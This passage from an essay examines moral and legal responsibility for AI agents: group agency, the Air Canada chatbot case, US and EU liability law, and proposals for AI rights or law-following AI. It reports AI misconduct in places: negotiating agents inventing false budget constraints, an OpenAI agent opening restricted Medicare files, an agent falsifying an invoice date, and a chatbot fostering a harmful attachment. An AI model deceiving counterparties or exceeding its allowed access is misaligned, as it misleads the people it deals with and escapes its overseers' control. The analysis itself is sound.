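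Of these factors, initiative and persistence are evidence of what the agent was aiming at, but an agent does not act more purposefully because its records are hard to interpret or because it works in a hospital. Opacity and context are instead reasons to make it easier for injured people to win their cases. They may be good reasons, but a legislature could act on them openly by changing who has to prove what, without calling the conduct intentional. Gervais and Nay also give the factors no weights, so two courts could reach different verdicts on the same facts.

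An experiment supports the persistence factor. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a small web service despite deliberately introduced faults, such as missing components and permission errors. It sometimes gave up, but it never replaced the task with a different one. In a second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They always reached agreement, and they invented budget limits and cost pressures that their instructions didn't mention. A company that knows this can foresee that its negotiating agent may lie. The evidence would be stronger if other researchers repeated the experiments, because the AI coding agent Claude Code designed them, ran them and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering.

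### When a group is fit to be held responsible

Those who think an AI system could itself be responsible often start from companies. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set out when a group is fit to be held responsible, using the conditions that Dai later applied to AI systems. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates them as follows:

1. **Moral agency:** the entity can judge what is right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.
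2. **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to judge its choices, or reasonable access to it.
3. **Control:** it has the control required to choose between its options.

A company can meet these conditions through its procedures. It may have an ethics committee that reviews plans, staff who gather the relevant information and managers who can stop a project. Outsiders can challenge its decisions by giving reasons, and it can answer those reasons or change the decision.

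The practical case for holding groups responsible comes from disasters such as the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, which killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have filled this gap, though he accepts that such a gap does not by itself make a company responsible.

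We can challenge the natural reply that a company's judgements are only those of its directors by imagining a ferry company with three directors. They agree that its ships need a warning light if, and only if, the doors could be left open and the crew would fail to notice.

| | Could the doors be left open? | Would the crew fail to notice? | Fit a warning light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
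| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers are not. If the company follows the majority on the first two questions, it has to fit the light, although two of the three directors oppose it. List and Pettit proved more general results of this kind. To stay consistent, a company cannot always adopt the majority view on each question, so its judgement may differ from that of most of its members.

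List extends the argument to AI systems. None of the three conditions involves biology, and he suggests that a company is an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. Designers make an AI system what it is, but parents also do much to shape their children and are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. On his view, humans are responsible for an AI system's act to the extent that they knowingly operated the system, authorised its use or designed it. Their combined responsibility may be less than a human would have had for the same act. He did not claim that existing systems met the conditions.

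Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, argues that if an AI system had the features for which we recognise companies as agents, it would be inconsistent to deny it similar rights. She thinks each right should fit what the system can do and come with duties. For example, a system with the right to make a contract would also have a duty to perform it.

### Companies contain people

The obvious difference between companies and AI systems is that companies have human members. When a regulator persuades a company that one of its practices is wrong, people in the company understand the argument and change the practice. An AI system has no members to do this for it. Earlier critics of the analogy made related points about the shame and freedom of choice of a company's members.

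List replies that the company as a whole must respond to reasons, but it doesn't matter how, and a machine could do so through a different mechanism. This shows that an AI system doesn't need members, but we can expect a company to be capable of moral judgement because we know that its members are. We have to establish this capacity separately for an AI system, and tests of language models' moral judgement have given mixed results.

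The example of the directors doesn't remove the difference either, because people still supplied every judgement that went into the company's conclusion, even though that conclusion was not the majority's. List answers that an AI system is even more independent of humans than a company is, because its designers only cause its attitudes, whereas a company's attitudes are made up from those of its members. This is a reason to think that the system is a separate agent, but not that it is a responsible one, since a guard dog is also a separate agent from its trainer. The analogy therefore defeats the claim that only living things can be responsible, but it doesn't show that any particular AI system is responsible. It can also be used to argue against AI responsibility. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä adapt arguments about group responsibility to conclude that a robot's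 engineered history would undermine its autonomy.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take full responsibility. The system or its representatives might also need assets or insurance to pay for harm. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, considers the demand for moral AI too onerous, because it is technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring responsibility fills a responsibility gap only if there is an independent reason to hold the new bearer responsible. This is a good point about blame, since a company could not make a junior employee blameworthy by paying him to accept the blame. The objection is weaker for liability, because an insurer can agree to pay for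 a fire it did not cause.

### Who answers under current law

No US state or EU country treats an AI system as a legal person. The best-known case on this question involved Air Canada's chatbot. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*, Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking. Staff later said they could not, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference in fare.

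Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) explains that the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal awarded him about $650 in damages.

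The case is weaker authority on AI personhood than its fame suggests. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that an employee represented the airline and that apparently nobody presented evidence about what kind of program the chatbot was. The tribunal interpreted the airline's badly explained argument as a claim that the chatbot was a person, which the airline may never have meant. Small-claims decisions like this one also don't bind other courts.

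Some American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah prohibited its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising AI personhood. These laws prevent a court from declaring an agent a person, but they do not settle which human or company should pay for any harm it causes. They may also still allow an AI system to act through a company. Gervais and Nay claim that the law of several states already lets an AI system run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If they are right, the company would be the legal person, and the AI system would not need to be one.

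California has dealt more directly with the question of who pays. Under a law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the bakery and its supplier were in California, the firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent changed the date on its own. It could still argue that the false date cost the supplier nothing, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. The supplier would still have to prove the rest of its case.

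The European Parliament considered the opposite approach in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to explore a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom List quotes, accused manufacturers of trying to absolve themselves of responsibility by seeking personhood for robots. The Commission never proposed such a status, and the Parliament said in a 2020 resolution on liability that AI systems had no legal personality.

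Europe instead extended the rules for defective products. The new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Someone harmed by a defective AI system will not have to prove that its manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume either once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The court may also consider how the system's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

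The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, except data used for professional purposes. It would cover family photographs that a defective agent deleted from a home computer, but not Maria's survey data, which she needed for her job. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal on AI liability, which would have helped people whose claims depended on proving fault. Maria would have to rely on contracts and national law.

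### Files on a Medicare portal

In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent has no legal status in Australia, so a court could not fine it or order it to give evidence. Only people and organisations could answer legally for what it did, above all OpenAI as its developer.

The agent's lack of legal status makes a criminal charge difficult, though not impossible. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence only if the offender intended to cause the access and knew that it was unauthorised. If no employee intended an agent to open the restricted files, there may be no human who meets these conditions. But the Code lets a court attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. Prosecutors of an AI developer would want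 to know what earlier tests had shown and how managers had responded. The agent's goal would matter as evidence of what its developer should have expected.

### Safe tools or responsible members of society

Current law treats AI agents as things that others are responsible for. Rosenbloom suggests that developers should aim to build AI systems that are responsible members of society and not only safe tools. A safe tool does no harm when people use it properly, but a responsible member of society would also have to recognise obligations to people other than its user, and refuse some of the user's requests for their sake. Rosenbloom thinks obligations become more compelling when things truly matter to an agent, so good behaviour alone would not be enough to meet his aim.

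His proposal also involves guardians and governors. The names suggest two ways of dealing with an agent that is not ready to act alone. A guardian answers for a child, and a governor stops an engine from running too fast. An AI agent might earn more freedom in stages, as most people accept a teenager can. But a teenager's character doesn't usually change overnight, whereas a new version of a model may behave quite differently from the one that earned people's trust.

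In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make the more limited proposal that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the people they work for tell them to. Human subordinates sometimes refuse criminal orders because they fear prison or have a conscience, but a perfectly obedient agent would carry them out. The law could impose duties directly on AI agents without granting them rights, so the agents would not have to be legal persons. The bakery's agent would have a duty not to falsify the invoice, even if the baker asked it to. That is an easy case, but many laws depend on what is reasonable or on what somebody intended, so an agent would often have to make judgements on which lawyers disagree.

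In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI agents some rights in order to protect humans. They argue that humans and AI systems with conflicting goals could be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does. The rights to make contracts, own property and sue would let the two sides trade, which would give both a reason to keep the peace. For example, suppose peaceful trade earns each side 3 units a year, while a surprise attack earns the attacker 5 units in the first year but only 1 a year afterwards, because trade has ended. Over three years, each side would earn 9 units by keeping the peace, but an attacker would earn only 7. A side that cared only about the first year would still attack, because it would earn 5 units instead of 3.

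The argument requires AI systems to have lasting goals of their own and to keep benefiting from trade, though it doesn't require them to feel anything. Zhou and Ackerman's experiments provide little evidence that current models are motivated by their stated preferences. A system that could produce everything it needed would also have less reason to keep trading.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart. They argue that people can confer whichever parts solve a practical problem without first settling whether an AI system is conscious. If an agent went on trading after its owner died, a court might want something it could name in a lawsuit and a fund to pay claims, but it would not need to give the agent a vote. Admiralty law already takes a similar approach to ships,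 allowing a claimant to sue the ship itself and have it seized and sold, which helps when the owner is abroad or unknown.

A group at Harvard uses dogs and their owners as its model for AI agents. A dog pursues its own goals and learns from correction, and people can live closely with it without considering it morally responsible. The law places the risk on the animal's keeper. As Gervais and Nay describe the American rules, a keeper may be strictly liable for harm by a wild animal, or by a domestic one that the keeper knows to be dangerous, and courts don't have to consider what the animal intended. They also note that nobody engineers an animal's objectives, as companies do with AI. When a company has shaped an AI agent's objectives, it would seem unfair to hold only the agent's owner liable for the harm it causes.

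On the dog model, the flour supplier would recover its money from whoever keeps the agent, which might be the bakery or the firm. If the agent had followed O'Keefe's rule, there would have been no false invoice. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, the supplier could sue the agent and collect from the agent's own property. Leibo's approach would allow any of these arrangements, depending on what worked. For an ordinary bakery with a known address, a court seems to have little reason to choose anything more elaborate than the dog model.

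### Objections to legal and social membership

Joanna Bryson has opposed AI membership of society since at least 2010, when she published an essay with the deliberately provocative title "Robots Should Be Slaves". She argued that people design, own and are responsible for robots, and should avoid building any to which they would owe anything. In 2017 Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that if AI systems had legal personhood, people might use them to shield themselves from liability, and the systems might violate human rights with nobody able to hold them to account.

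List's position is closer to Bryson's than it looks. He would give AI systems only "derivative" rights, which depend on whether they serve the interests of beings that matter in themselves, such as humans and perhaps some animals. A university has the right to own buildings for this sort of reason. List suspected that AI personhood would not meet this standard while systems had only limited autonomy. He and Bryson could therefore agree on the standard and disagree only about whether some future system would meet it.

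Dennett thought that an intentional system could in principle become responsible, but he came to fear machines that only seem to be people. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, he called them "counterfeit people" and proposed outlawing making them or passing them on, as the law does with counterfeit money. He thought that if people could no longer tell whether they were dealing with a human being, they would lose the trust that a free society depends on.

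A wrongful death lawsuit in Florida, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, shows that convincing imitation can be dangerous even when users know they are talking to a machine. A 14-year-old boy took his own life after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot. His mother claimed that the company designed its product to encourage such attachments and failed to protect minors. In 2025 the court allowed the main claims to proceed, without deciding whether they were true. Gervais and Nay emphasise that the court could analyse the design and foreseeable risks of the chatbot without treating it as a person.

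People who favour limited legal status for AI can accept much of Dennett's argument. If an agent had a registered identity and told everyone that it was an AI system, it would be no more counterfeit than a company. But it could still encourage people to treat it as a friend, so disclosure alone would not have answered the complaint in the Florida case.

Another objection is that AI membership would help people launder responsibility by passing their own choices through a machine so that nobody could hold them to account. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham described a similar practice in 2019 as "agency laundering". Waltermann replies that the law can hold both an AI system and the humans behind it responsible, and List points out that a company's legal personhood does not absolve its directors. California's ban on the autonomy defence shows how a legislature can put this into practice.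 It may be harder to control whom the public blames, as Kneer and Stuart's fertiliser experiment suggested.

Zucca's objection about thinly funded entities is harder to answer. Suppose a company puts a risky AI agent into a separate legal entity that holds only $10,000. Each year the agent has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10,000 a year, but the entity can lose no more than it has, so the expected cost to the company is only $100. Society would benefit from spending almost $10,000 a year to prevent the accident, yet the company would save money by spending nothing. If the accident happened, the victims would receive one cent for every dollar they lost.

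A legislature could require the entity to hold more money or buy insurance, as List suggests for high-stakes systems. A premium of about $10,000 a year would make the company pay the expected cost of the damage, and the insurer might lower the premium if the agent became safer. But insurance works well only if the insurer can estimate the risk, which is difficult for an agent whose model may change every few months. Courts can also sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts if the company was a sham.

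Ordinary companies create the same problem, and societies tolerate it partly because limited liability encourages people to invest in useful but risky businesses. Supporters of A-corps and other separate legal entities for AI agents would have to show a comparable benefit. They may be able to do so for an agent that has no owner or whose owner nobody can find. But when a company is already using the agent, a separate entity mainly lets that company limit what it pays.
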